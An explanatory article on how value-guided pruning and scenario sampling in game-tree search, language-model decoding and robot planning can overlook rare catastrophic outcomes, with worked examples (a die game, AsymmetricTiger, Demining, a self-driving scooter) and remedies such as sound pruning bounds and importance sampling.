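# How value-guided pruning in search can hide rare catastrophic outcomes

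## What does a search examine, and what does it leave out?

In artificial intelligence, search means planning by looking ahead. A program works out where each available action could lead, scores the situations it reaches, and picks the action with the best prospects. Chess and Go programs work this way, and since about 2023 many systems that use language models to solve problems in several steps have too. None of them can follow every possible future to its end, so they follow some and drop the rest, usually based on an estimate of how good or how likely each one is.

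This practice, value-guided pruning, makes search feasible, and most of the branches it drops are unimportant. The exceptions that matter here are branches that look unimportant and get little or no examination but contain an outcome bad enough that the program should have chosen differently.

### A small tree

The standard picture of a search is a tree. The root is the present situation, the branches are the things that can happen next, and each branching point is a node. For example, in a board game with a hundred-sided die, suppose the player to move can make a quiet move or a bold one. The root is a decision node because the player chooses what happens next. The quiet move leads to an opponent node, where the opponent picks between two replies, one worth +4 to the player and the other +7. The bold move leads to a chance node, where a die roll determines the outcome. Any roll from 1 to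 99 is worth +6 to the player, and a roll of 100 is worth −300.

The program chooses a move by carrying values back from the ends of the tree to the root. At the opponent node it takes the minimum, 4, because a competent opponent will pick the most damaging reply. At the chance node it takes the average weighted by probability, which is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−300) = 2.94. At the root it takes the larger value, 4, so it plays the quiet move. This procedure is called expectiminimax, or minimax when there are no chance nodes. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) credits it to Donald Michie in 1966 and treats it as the standard method for two-player games with chance.

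The example is easy because every line ends immediately. In a real game, the program has to stop searching before the game ends, so it needs a value estimate, a numerical prediction of how well things will go from a given position (or, for a language model, from a given partial text). Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes the typical chess version as a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility and king safety. Newer programs learn the estimate with a neural network. Hand-built estimates are crude, and Plaat points out that minimax does nothing to smooth their errors. A long sequence of maxima tends to amplify noise, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to be chosen as the maximum. He adds, however, that deeper search seldom makes play worse in practice.

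### Why no program searches the whole tree

A tree with *b* choices at each step and a depth of *d* steps has *b* to the power *d* paths. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives the classic estimate for chess, and Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, sets out the arithmetic. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side. A game has about 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000 to the power 40, or 10^120, variations.

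Many of those variations pass through the same positions. Counting each position only once reduces the number to about 10^47, but Plaat calculates that examining them all at a billionth of a second each would still take 3 × 10^30 years.

Chance makes the tree grow faster. If each of *b* moves can be followed by *n* possible dice rolls, each turn multiplies the size of the tree by *b* times *n*. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues note in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) that this limits the classic methods to looking only a few turns ahead in large games of chance, and that their play then depends heavily on the quality of the value estimate.

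So a program must leave out part of the tree. It can reduce the depth by stopping early and using the estimate, or reduce the width by ignoring some branches at a node. Most programs do both.

### What the common methods drop

Alpha-beta pruning narrows a minimax search without changing its answer. Plaat works through a tree with two moves at the root. The opponent's replies to the first move are worth 3 and 6 to the player, so that move is worth 3. The program then finds that one reply to the second move is worth 2. The opponent can therefore hold the player to 2 or less after the second move, and the player can already get 3 from the first. The program skips the remaining reply because its value cannot change the result.

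The search decides what to cut using two bounds, alpha and beta, which record the best result each side can already force. This pruning is sound, meaning that it provably leaves the chosen action unchanged. For a tree with ten choices at each of six levels, and so a million leaves, Plaat's formula gives a best case of 1,999 leaves examined, which the book approximates as the square root of a million, 1,000. To reach the best case, the program must try the strongest moves first. With a bad enough ordering, it examines every leaf.

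The proof covers only the tree that the program was set to search. If the search stops six moves deep, alpha-beta returns the same result as minimax would at that depth, including any errors from the value estimates.

Sound pruning is possible at chance nodes too, though it has less information to use. Lanctot and colleagues describe Star1, Ballard's 1983 method, which uses the best and worst possible values for any outcome the program has not yet searched. Suppose that every value in the die game lies between −300 and +10. After the program has searched the quiet move and the 99% outcome of the bold one, the bold move's value must lie between 2.94 and 6.04. The quiet move's value of 4 falls inside that range, so the program cannot prove which move is better without searching the 1% branch.

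Forward pruning is a less careful alternative, in which the program drops a move because some rule or estimate suggests it is unimportant, and accepts some chance of error. Shannon's paper already contrasts an exhaustive "Type A" program with a selective "Type B" one.

Go pushed programmers much further towards selectivity. A Go position offers around 200 moves against about 35 in the middle of a chess game, and for decades nobody found a quick value estimate that worked well. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, gets around both problems by sampling. Each simulation starts at the root and goes through four steps:

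1. Select: walk down the existing tree, choosing a branch at each node by a fixed rule.
2. Expand: add a new node at the bottom.
3. Play out: continue from there to the end of the game, in the original version with random moves.
4. Back up: record the result at every node along the path.

After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most often. In this basic form, a node's value is the average of the results recorded there, even at an opponent node, where minimax would take the minimum. The averages approach minimax values only as the simulations concentrate on the best replies.

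The selection rule does the pruning. The standard one is UCT, from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. At each node the program picks the move *i* with the highest value of

average result of *i* + *c* × √(ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of visits to the node, *n*ᵢ the number of those that went to move *i*, and *c* a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, and it grows slowly for as long as the program neglects a move. At opponent nodes the rule works from the opponent's side, so the neglected replies are those that look weak for the opponent.

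UCT never removes a move, but extra search adds few visits to a weak one. If the average results of two moves have settled at 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* is 1, the formula gives the weaker move about 50 of the first 10,000 visits and about 85 of the first million.

Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that, in general, the expected number of visits to an inferior move grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of visits, and that every move is guaranteed a number of visits that also grows with the logarithm. They also prove that the chance of picking the wrong move at the root approaches zero as the number of simulations grows without limit, but this does not guarantee the right choice after any particular number of simulations.

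This is soft pruning, in which the branch stays in the tree but gets so few visits that it cannot affect the decision. If one of those visits produces a surprising result, the branch's average shifts and the rule may send more simulations there, which cannot happen once ordinary pruning has removed a branch.

Many later programs add a prior, the probability that a policy network (a neural network trained to propose moves) gives to a move before any search. PUCT, the usual variant of UCT, scales the bonus for little-visited moves by this prior. A move with a low prior therefore starts with a small bonus, and the program may neglect it before getting any results for it.

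### Trees made of text

Search applies to language models because their possible outputs also form a tree. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the root, each partial text as a node and each finished output as a leaf.

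Each step in this tree usually leads to only one possible next state. When a model reasons step by step, that state is the text so far plus the new step, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. Rarity comes from the model's own probabilities, because it would almost never write some continuations.

Beam search builds an output step by step while keeping only a fixed number of partial outputs, called the beam. With a beam of 4 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the program keeps four of 200,000 possible extensions at each step. The standard version scores each extension by adding the logarithms of its token probabilities, so the program drops those that are less likely under the model. Hariri and colleagues stress that this score does not directly measure how useful the finished text will be.

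Other versions replace or supplement likelihood with a scorer, meaning any model that ranks outputs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions verifiers and reward models in this role. Either way, once the search has dropped every partial text leading to some answer, no amount of later computation can recover it.

Best-of-N prunes only after the outputs are complete. The program draws N outputs from the model, a scorer rates each one, and the program returns the one with the highest score and discards the other N − 1. The search also leaves out every text that the model could have written but didn't in those N draws. That omission depends only on the model's sampling probabilities, not on any score.

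Neither method has anything like the alpha-beta proof. Hariri and colleagues do define a sound check for partial texts, which rejects a text only if every possible completion would fail, but they note that learned value and reward models generally offer no such guarantee.

### When a rare outcome counts as catastrophic

A search can ignore some rare disasters and still choose the right move. In the die game, a program that ignored the roll of 100 would value the bold move at 6 and choose it over the quiet move, which is worth 4. That choice is wrong when the bad roll loses 300 points, because the bold move's true average is then 2.94. If the bad roll lost 100 points instead, it would still be far worse than anything else in the game, but the bold move would average 4.94 and the program's choice would be right. The two moves have equal averages when the loss is 194 points, so ignoring the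 bad roll leads to the wrong choice only when the loss is larger than that.

A rare catastrophic outcome is an outcome of low probability whose loss is large enough to change which action is best. Whether a loss is large enough depends on the alternatives. If the quiet move were worth only 2, the 300-point loss would no longer change the decision. "Best" here means having the highest average value, and someone who cared more about the worst cases would set the threshold at a smaller loss.

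Plaat gives an example of the same effect with gains. One slot machine pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, and another pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second is worth twice as much per play on average, 2 dollars instead of 1. But it has about a 90% chance of paying nothing in its first 50 plays, while the first machine will almost certainly have paid something by then. A short trial will probably miss the rare payout that makes the second machine better.

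Some searches drop or neglect branches based on their estimated value or likelihood. When does this make a search miss an improbable outcome that should have changed its choice? Which changes to the search would prevent this, and what drawbacks would they have?

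## When is it safe to drop a low-value branch, and when is it dangerous?

Whether it is safe to drop a branch depends mostly on who controls it. At a decision node, the program takes the largest value, so a missing branch can make the position look worse than it is but never better. At an opponent node, it takes the smallest value, so a missing branch can only make the position look better. At a chance node, it takes an average, so a missing outcome can shift the value either way.

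A program that ignores some of its own moves therefore errs towards underestimating its position. Suppose it has moves worth 4, 2.94 and −500 and drops the last one. It still plays the move worth 4, as it would have done anyway. If the dropped move was really worth 9, the program misses 5 points but still gets the 4 it expected. The same holds deeper in the tree, because a value that is too low at one node can only lower the values above it. As long as everything else in the search is right, the program gets at least what it expects.

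Dropping a low-value branch is dangerous when it is the only escape from a position where every other move loses. Even then, there is some warning, because all the moves the program kept look bad.

### Why alpha-beta is safe

Alpha-beta can safely skip opponent replies, which would normally be dangerous, because it skips them only after finding a reason to avoid the position altogether. In Plaat's tree, described earlier, the first move was worth 3 and one reply to the second move limited the player to 2, so the program skipped the other reply.

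If the skipped reply has an unknown value *v*, the value at the root is max(3, min(2, *v*)). The inner term can never exceed 2, so the expression equals 3 for every *v*. If *v* is −1,000,000, the second move is a catastrophe, but the program already avoids it. If *v* is +1,000,000, the opponent will choose the reply worth 2 instead. Skipping a reply may well make the second move look far better than it is, but the program uses the 2 only as an upper bound on that move's value.

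In a larger tree, each node inherits an alpha and a beta from the nodes above it. Knuth and Moore showed in 1975 that the search returns a node's exact value if that value lies between alpha and beta. If the true value is at or below alpha, the returned number is too, and likewise for values at or above beta. A rough answer is enough in those two cases because one of the players already has an option at least as good elsewhere. At the root, the bounds start as wide as possible, so the answer there is exact. In *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified*, Nipkow (2024) reports proofs of this for several variants of the algorithm in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

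Star1 prunes chance nodes soundly by using bounds on the outcomes it has not searched. Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, gives an example with four equally likely outcomes worth between 0 and 10. After two are found to be worth 5 and 3, the average must lie between (5 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2 and (5 + 3 + 10 + 10)/4 = 7. A player already guaranteed 7 from another move can safely drop this branch without searching the other two outcomes.

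That rejection uses only the upper limit. If the worst possible value were −1,000,000 instead of 0, the upper limit would still be 7, and the program could reject the gamble just as early. But the lower limit would fall from 2 to about −500,000, so the program would have to search further to prove that the gamble beats a modest alternative. A sound search can therefore reject a gamble before examining its worst outcomes, but it usually has to examine them before accepting one. This caution limits how much work pruning can save. Ballard found that the simplest version of the method saved only 25–30% of the work of an exhaustive search, although an improved version saved more than half.

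Most programs want larger savings than that and give up the proof. A disaster can then stay hidden in four ways:

- The search drops a chance outcome because it is improbable.
- The search drops an opponent's reply because it looks weak for the opponent.
- The value estimate is wrong exactly where the disaster lies.
- Selection removes bad samples from the record that people inspect.

### Improbable outcomes

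Suppose action A yields 100 with probability 0.999 and −1,000,000 with probability 0.001. Its average value is 99.9 − 1,000 = −900.1. Action B always yields 50. A program that drops every outcome with a probability below 1% calculates A's value as 100 and picks it over B.

How wrong can such a rule be? Let *e* be the total probability of the dropped outcomes, *K* the average value of the outcomes that the program keeps, and *D* the average value of those it drops. The true value of the action is

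(1 − *e*) × *K* + *e* × *D*

Suppose a program drops outcomes with total probability *e* and average value *D*. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to compute the average value of the remaining outcomes, *K*. The difference between *K* and the true value is *e* × (*K* − *D*). *K* and *D* both lie within the range of possible values, so the error is at most *e* times that range.

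In the example, *e* is 0.001 and the range runs from −1,000,000 to 100, a width of 1,000,100, so the bound is 1,000.1. The actual error equals the bound because everything the program kept has a value of 100 and everything it dropped has a value of −1,000,000.

The bound also gives a test for whether a cut-off is safe. B's value is certain and the program rates A 50 points higher, so dropping outcomes from A cannot reverse the ranking if *e* times the range is less than 50. For that, *e* must be below about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. A 1% cut-off is 200 times too loose for this decision, though it would be safe if the worst loss were 1,000. When both actions have dropped outcomes, the gap between their values must exceed the two errors combined. If nobody can put a limit on the worst loss, no cut-off above zero passes the test.

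Small omissions add up, too. A program that drops 1% of the probability at each of 20 successive chance nodes has ignored about 18% of the total probability by the end. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* notes in its glossary that a probability-based cut-off works well when some outcomes are much likelier than others, but can fail when there are vast numbers of unlikely outcomes, since one of them may be bound to happen. For example, with 200 outcomes at 0.5% each, a 1% cut-off would drop all of them.

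Ignoring unlikely outcomes is often a good trade-off, though. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 young and 50 older adults steer a spaceship between planets that added or removed fuel, planning three moves at a time. One of the two available actions, a jump, had a 90% chance of reaching its target and a 5% chance of landing on each of two neighbouring planets. In a harder condition, those chances were 50% for the target and 25% for each neighbour.

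A full three-move plan has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 branches, and ignoring the unlikely landings reduces that to 8. In simulations, this shortcut did not lower the score in the easier condition. In the harder one, it still achieved 89% of the best possible score, on a scale where random play scores zero. The participants' choices also fitted a model with the shortcut better than one of full planning. Five per cent is 50 times the probability of A's disaster, but a planner in the easier condition could ignore it without lowering its score because no unlikely landing was bad enough to matter.

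One correction is to rank outcomes by probability times the size of the gain or loss. Ranking by probability alone gives A's good outcome 999 times the weight of its disaster. With the correction, the disaster scores 1,000 and the good outcome 99.9, so the program would examine the disaster first. But the program needs a rough estimate of the loss before it has searched the branch, which is also the main problem with the loss-weighted pruning rules discussed later.

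### Replies that look weak

The error bound does not make it safe to drop a branch at an opponent node. The quiet move in the die game allows replies worth +4 and +7 to the player, but it could also allow a third, worth −300, in which the opponent gives up a piece and then wins. Just after the sacrifice the player is a piece ahead, so a quick estimate might put the position at +9. A program that drops replies that look bad for the opponent would drop this one and still value the quiet move at +4.

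Leaving out the third reply causes an error of 304 points because an opponent chooses it. If the reply instead occurred by chance with a probability of 0.001, the error would be about 0.3 points. A policy network might give this reply a prior of 0.001, but that prior is only an estimate of how often such a move is played. An opponent who has seen the win will play it every time. The error would average about 0.3 points only against an opponent who overlooks the move 999 times in 1,000.

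Alpha-beta would skip this reply only after finding another good enough to rule out the quiet move, never because the reply looked weak. Here there is no such alternative, so alpha-beta would search it. Researchers have simulated pruning errors in game trees to study how often they change the move chosen at the root of a large tree.

### Estimates that fail where the disaster is

A search can also keep every branch it should and still miss a disaster, because at some point it stops and relies on the value estimate. Suppose the estimate is right for 99% of positions but gives the other 1% a value of +10 when they are really worth −300. In a position with 30 moves, if the errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one move leads to a misjudged position. If no correctly valued move is worth more than +6, the program will pick a misjudged one whenever there is one, so it will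 choose a disastrous move on about a quarter of its turns.

Deeper search would help if it reached the loss, but the program often uses the estimate to choose where to search deeper. *CHANCEPROBCUT* describes a forward-pruning method for chance nodes that relies on the strong correlation between search results at different depths. The program drops a chance event when the node's value is likely to fall outside the range that could affect the decision. In Stratego and Dice, this made the tree significantly smaller without making the moves worse.

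That is good evidence for typical positions in those games. But a correlation can be strong across thousands of positions but fail in the few where a deeper search would have found a disaster. Those few would hardly affect a measure of average quality.

### Bad samples that nobody sees

Best-of-N search may choose correctly and still mislead people about the underlying model. Suppose a language model produces a dangerous output 1% of the time, and N is 16. About 15% of requests will then produce at least one dangerous draft. If the scorer reliably ranks those drafts last, users will almost never see one.

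Discarding low-scoring drafts is protective as long as the scorer works. But someone who reads a few thousand returned outputs and finds nothing wrong may wrongly conclude that the model is safe to use without the scorer. With a single draw per request, the rate of bad outputs goes back to 1%. Keeping the discarded drafts and inspecting a sample would have revealed the problem.

### People stop at losses and miss the gains behind them

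The best-known experiment on pruning in human planning found an error in the opposite direction. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a planning game with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move had a fixed payoff. Most moves gained or lost 20 pence, one gained 140, and a few incurred a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on which of three groups the volunteer was in.

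The volunteers first learned the layout until they could reach a target box in 9 attempts out of 10. They then played 48 rounds, of which Huys and colleagues analysed the last 24. In each round the volunteer started from a random box and had to make 2 to 8 moves, trying to earn the largest total payoff.

From one starting box, a volunteer with three moves could avoid the large loss and finish with −20 + 20 − 20 = −20, or take the large loss first, then lose 20, then gain 140. In the 140 group, the second route also came to −20, so refusing to look past the large loss cost nothing. In the 70 group it came to +50, so anyone who refused gave up 70 pence. Across the whole game, avoiding large losses was never a mistake in the 140 group, but it often was in the other two.

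The volunteers in the 70 group took the profitable route when it began on the first move and the round was short, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came after two others.

To find out why, Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices. A model that assumed people always looked ahead to the end of the round predicted 77% of them. The best model predicted 91%. It assumed that people could stop thinking ahead at any step, with one probability after a large loss and another after every other move, and that they were generally drawn to boxes that had often led to rewards. The probability of stopping was higher after large losses for 14 of the 15 people in the 70 group, 12 of 16 in the 100 group and 14 of 15 in the 140 group. It did not differ detectably between the groups, even though stopping led to worse results for two of them.

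Huys and colleagues tested whether people's choices could be explained by a dislike of losses without any pruning, using models that let each payoff count for more or less than its face value. Consider a sequence that loses 20, loses 100 and then gains 140, for a total of +20. Someone who stops looking ahead at the large loss values the sequence at −120. To reach the same value after looking at the whole sequence, they would have to treat the loss of 100 as a loss of 240. The volunteers weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but the models still fitted better with pruning than without it.

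The evidence is indirect, because it comes from people's choices and not from a record of what they considered, but the finding has held up in later work. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found the same pruning in 61 people, 30 of them depressed. Those participants weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, so an exaggerated dislike of losses can't explain the result. The study used only the 140-point loss, where pruning does no harm. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* used the 70-point loss, and the model with pruning again fitted best.

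These people dropped continuations of their own moves, so their mistakes made a route look worse than it was. They lost some money and avoided some pain. A program that refused to look past any opponent's move that lost the opponent something would miss the sacrifice described earlier and judge its own position safer than it was.

### When are the misses systematic?

Finding some disasters among the dropped branches doesn't show that value-guided pruning misses disasters systematically. A program that dropped 40% of branches at random would also drop about 40% of the disastrous ones. A second run with new random choices would keep about 60% of those, so only about 16% of all the disastrous branches would be dropped in both runs.

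The misses form a pattern only if the program drops disastrous branches more often than otherwise similar harmless ones, and repeats its mistakes so that running it again does not reveal them. A fixed rule with fixed estimates repeats its mistakes because it drops the same branches every time. Whether it drops disastrous branches more often than harmless ones depends on the rule.

A probability cut-off treats gains and losses alike, dropping a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a million as readily as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it. A bias toward overlooking disasters appears if rare outcomes are more often losses than gains, or if risky actions pay better in the usual case, as A does compared with B. Suppose two actions each have an expected value of 50. If the first carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, it must pay about 1,051 the rest of the time. If the second carries the same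 chance of gaining 1,000,000, it must usually lose about 951. A program that ignores the rare outcomes will always pick the first, even if hidden gains are as common as hidden losses.

There is stronger reason to expect pruning errors to follow a pattern at opponent nodes. A rule that drops sacrifices will miss the winning ones along with the pointless ones, and an opponent who discovers this can aim for positions with winning sacrifices in every game. It is less clear whether errors in value estimates follow a pattern. There is reason to suspect that learned estimates are worse in kinds of positions that were rare in training, which may include disasters, but this needs to be measured for each system.

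One way to test whether pruning drops disastrous branches more often than harmless ones is to take many trees small enough to search completely, mark the disasters, and record which branches the pruned search drops. The two rates should be compared among branches of the same depth and probability. A collection of spectacular failures isn't enough for this comparison, because it leaves out the disasters that the search caught and the harmless branches that it dropped.

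## Do planners that simulate a sample of futures miss rare disasters?

A probability cut-off drops the same outcomes every time, but many planners for robots and vehicles sample outcomes at random instead. They run a simulator of the world a few hundred times, draw each chance event at its natural rate, and pick the action that does best on average. This method doesn't exclude improbable outcomes, but it seldom draws one.

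If a disaster has probability *p*, a single run avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* independent runs all avoid it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*K*

If a planner simulates 500 runs, the chance that none of them includes a 1-in-100 disaster is 0.7%, but for a 1-in-1,000 disaster it is 61%. The planner needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance that the 1-in-1,000 disaster appears at least once.

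Seeing it once may not be enough, because the planner also needs to know roughly how likely it is. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, give the typical error in an estimated probability, as a fraction of the probability itself, as about

1 / √(*Kp*)

Here *Kp* is the number of disasters the sample should contain on average. If that number is 5, the estimate is typically off by about 45%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 expected disasters, which means 10,000 runs for a 1-in-100 event and 100,000 for a 1-in-1,000 event. (The same formula limits testers who estimate how often a finished system fails.)

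### Planning on 500 scenarios

A robot with noisy sensors doesn't know exactly what state the world is in. Its planner therefore works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner of this kind that considers only a fixed number of sampled scenarios. Each scenario has a starting state, drawn from the current belief, and a list of random numbers that settle every later chance event, so any given sequence of actions has exactly one result within that scenario.

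DESPOT builds a tree that contains all of the robot's actions, but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With 9 actions, 16 possible observations and a depth of 5, a full tree has about 62 billion paths. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT reduces this to at most about 30 million, entirely by omitting observations at chance nodes.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a planner may need an enormous number of scenarios in the worst case, but they found that 500 can work well for some very large problems. They also penalize complicated plans, because a plan that closely fits 500 scenarios may depend on chance features of the sample. The penalty can't make the planner account for a disaster that appears in none of the scenarios.

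*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2016) tested DESPOT on AsymmetricTiger, a small game with such a disaster. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, the left one with probability 99% and the right one with probability 1%. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door without the tiger. It loses 100 points if it opens the left door and the tiger is there, and 10,000 if it opens the right door and the tiger is there. It can also give up 1 point to listen before opening a door, which gives the tiger's correct location 85% of the time.

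With 500 scenarios and a second of planning time per move, DESPOT averaged −2.20 points. POMCP, which applies UCT to problems with uncertain states, averaged −5.60. Two versions of DESPOT modified to sample the dangerous state more often averaged 3.70 and 3.75. These versions came close to the best possible score with 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT did not with 500.

### Why 500 scenarios are too few

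Before the agent has listened, the right door is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1 points. DESPOT will almost always reject it then, because only 0.7% of 500-scenario samples contain no bad scenario, and a single bad one lowers the door's average to about −10 points.

The trouble starts when the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is really on the right falls to

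(0.01 × 0.15) / (0.01 × 0.15 + 0.99 × 0.85) ≈ 0.0018

Opening the right door now has an expected value of about −7.8, so the agent should listen again. But a sample of 500 scenarios has a 41% chance of containing no bad case. When that happens, the planner estimates the value at +10 and opens the door.

This happens even though the estimate is right on average. In the other 59% of samples the door looks worth about −20, and the average over both cases is −7.8. But the planner draws only one sample, and if that sample contains no tigers, it opens the door.

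Part of the problem is that a sample of 500 scenarios is too coarse. The right door breaks even when the chance of a tiger is about 1 in 1,000, but the rate estimated from 500 scenarios can only be zero, 1 in 500, 2 in 500 and so on. With 2,500 scenarios, no tiger would appear in only about 1% of samples. The planner would still overrate the door in about 18% of samples, because one or two bad cases in 2,500 are too few to outweigh the good ones. With 10,000 scenarios, it would overrate the door in about 2% of samples.

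Sampling can also exaggerate the danger. After a second reassuring sound, the probability of a tiger on the right is only 0.03%, and opening that door is worth about +6.9 points. But 15% of samples contain at least one bad scenario, which makes opening the door look worth −10 or less. The planner then listens again and loses 1 point, whereas underestimating the danger risks losing 10,000.

AsymmetricTiger does not violate DESPOT's mathematical guarantee, which Luo and colleagues state as a limit on how far a plan's true value is likely to fall below its estimate. The limit includes an error term that is proportional to the range of rewards and shrinks as the number of scenarios grows. In this game the range is 10,010 points. With 500 scenarios and 95% confidence, the error term exceeds 40 points even under the most favourable choice of the other constants. The ordinary prize is 10 points,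 so the guarantee is almost no help in deciding whether to open the door.

Changing what the planner maximises would not be enough either. A planner that maximised CVaR, the average result over a given worst fraction of cases, could still average only the cases it had sampled.

### Drawing the disaster on purpose

The better versions of DESPOT use importance sampling, which draws important rare events more often than they naturally occur and reweights the results to remove the bias. Each scenario's weight is its natural probability divided by the probability that the planner draws it.

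In AsymmetricTiger, the planner draws the dangerous state 60% of the time instead of 1%. Of 500 scenarios, about 300 will then have the tiger on the right, each with a weight of 0.01/0.60, or 1/60. The other 200 will have a weight of 0.99/0.40, or 2.475. The estimated value of opening the right door straight away is

(300 × 1/60 × −10,000 + 200 × 2.475 × 10) / 500 = −90.1

which is the correct value. The reweighting means that the planner does not treat the tiger as common. It only gets a steadier estimate of what the tiger costs.

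The 60% comes from a learning procedure. Luo and colleagues ran ordinary DESPOT many times in simulation and recorded the total reward that followed each state. They scored each state by adding the square of its average total reward to the variance of that total, then taking the square root. States score highly if they lead to large gains or losses, or to highly unpredictable results. The safe state scored about 5 and the dangerous one about 756. Multiplying each score by the state's natural probability gives a safe-to-dangerous ratio of about 40 to 60.

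These scores are also why 32 scenarios were enough. If the planner applies them after one reassuring sound, it will draw the dangerous state about 21% of the time, so the chance that all 32 scenarios miss it is less than 1 in 1,000.

Luo and colleagues compared the planners on four more tasks. The scores below are average total rewards with 95% confidence intervals. Normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of scenarios, which introduces a small bias but often makes the estimate less erratic.

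| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | Importance sampling | Importance sampling, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AsymmetricTiger | −5.60 ± 1.51 | −2.20 ± 1.78 | 3.70 ± 0.49 | 3.75 ± 0.47 |
| CollisionAvoidance | −4.19 ± 0.07 | −1.05 ± 0.27 | −0.87 ± 0.19 | −0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Demining | −17.11 ± 2.74 | −11.09 ± 2.45 | −3.45 ± 1.76 | −3.69 ± 1.80 |
| RockSample | 15.32 ± 0.28 | 18.37 ± 0.28 | 18.30 ± 0.32 | 18.68 ± 0.28 |
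| Pocman | 294.16 ± 4.06 | 317.90 ± 4.17 | 315.13 ± 4.92 | 326.92 ± 3.89 |

In the Demining task, a robot searches a 10 × 10 field in which each square has a 5% chance of holding a mine. Its sensor reads the neighbouring squares with 90% accuracy. It earns 10 points for each mine it reports correctly, loses 10 for each false report, and loses 1,000 if it steps on a mine. Importance sampling improved the score by more than 7 points, and the robot set off fewer mines. This is the most persuasive result, because the task has about 10^49 possible states and DESPOT was a core part of the system that won a real demining competition in 2015.

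In CollisionAvoidance, an aircraft crosses a grid towards a moving obstacle. It loses 1 point for each step in which it changes course and 1,000 points if it collides. Only the normalised version clearly outperformed DESPOT here, as the other version's advantage was within the margin of error.

RockSample, in which a robot collects good rocks and avoids bad ones, has no rare state with a large loss, and importance sampling made no real difference there. Luo and colleagues also point out that importance sampling can't help in the original tiger game. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and the penalty is the same for both, so the planner would sample both states equally anyway.

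Results on Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, show that choosing good sampling probabilities can be difficult. Being caught costs 100 points, so Luo and colleagues tried making ghosts chase the player more often in the samples, by the same amount at every distance. The planner scored 317.02, no better than DESPOT. With learned probabilities, which raised the rate of chasing by different amounts at different distances, it scored 326.92.

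Importance sampling has drawbacks even when the probabilities come from data. Drawing dangerous scenarios more often means drawing others less often, so those get larger weights, and the error term in the guarantee grows with the largest possible weight. The planner can also learn about a disaster only if it occurs in the simulated runs used for learning. Luo, Bai and colleagues used 50,000 runs per task in a longer version of *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, which is plenty for the 1-in-100 tiger. But a disaster that occurs in one run in a million would be absent from all 50,000 about 95% of the time. Learning in advance allows far more runs than a robot has time for between moves, but even those can miss a sufficiently rare event.

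A planner can measure a rare risk with fewer simulations if it knows where the danger lies. Janson and colleagues' planner looks for a short path that keeps a robot's chance of collision below a limit such as 1%. It knows where the obstacles are, so it shifts the random disturbances in its simulations to push the robot towards them, then reweights the results to correct for the shift. Plain simulation would need about 38,000 runs to measure a 1% risk to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the experiments, the planner used between about 1,700 and 3,000 runs on average for an entire search, although it also used a second statistical technique and stopped early when it could.

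A common shortcut is to add up the risk at each point along the path instead of running simulations. In one experiment by Janson and colleagues, this gave an estimated risk of 23% for paths whose true risk was 1%. The estimate is too high because it counts a single near miss again at each neighbouring point. A planner that relies on this sum won't overlook the danger, but it may take a long detour or find no acceptable path.

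### Pedestrians who change direction

Luo and colleagues also tested importance sampling on Scooter, a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person through crowds of pedestrians. The planner decides three times a second whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. It has time to simulate only 100 scenarios, so it will miss a 1-in-100 event 37% of the time.

Luo and colleagues examined near-collisions under ordinary DESPOT and found three kinds of event missing from the samples: a pedestrian suddenly heading for a different destination, the command to slow down failing several times in a row, and a distracted pedestrian walking straight into the vehicle's path. There was too little driving data to learn the sampling probabilities, so the researchers raised them by hand for these events.

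In a staged test, a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then abruptly turned towards a garage. Before the turn, almost none of the scenarios DESPOT sampled had the pedestrian going to the garage, so the vehicle accelerated. Once the pedestrian turned, the planner updated its belief and tried to slow down, but the vehicle was already going too fast and had to make an emergency stop. With importance sampling, the vehicle held its speed at the first decision, slowed in time and let the pedestrian pass.

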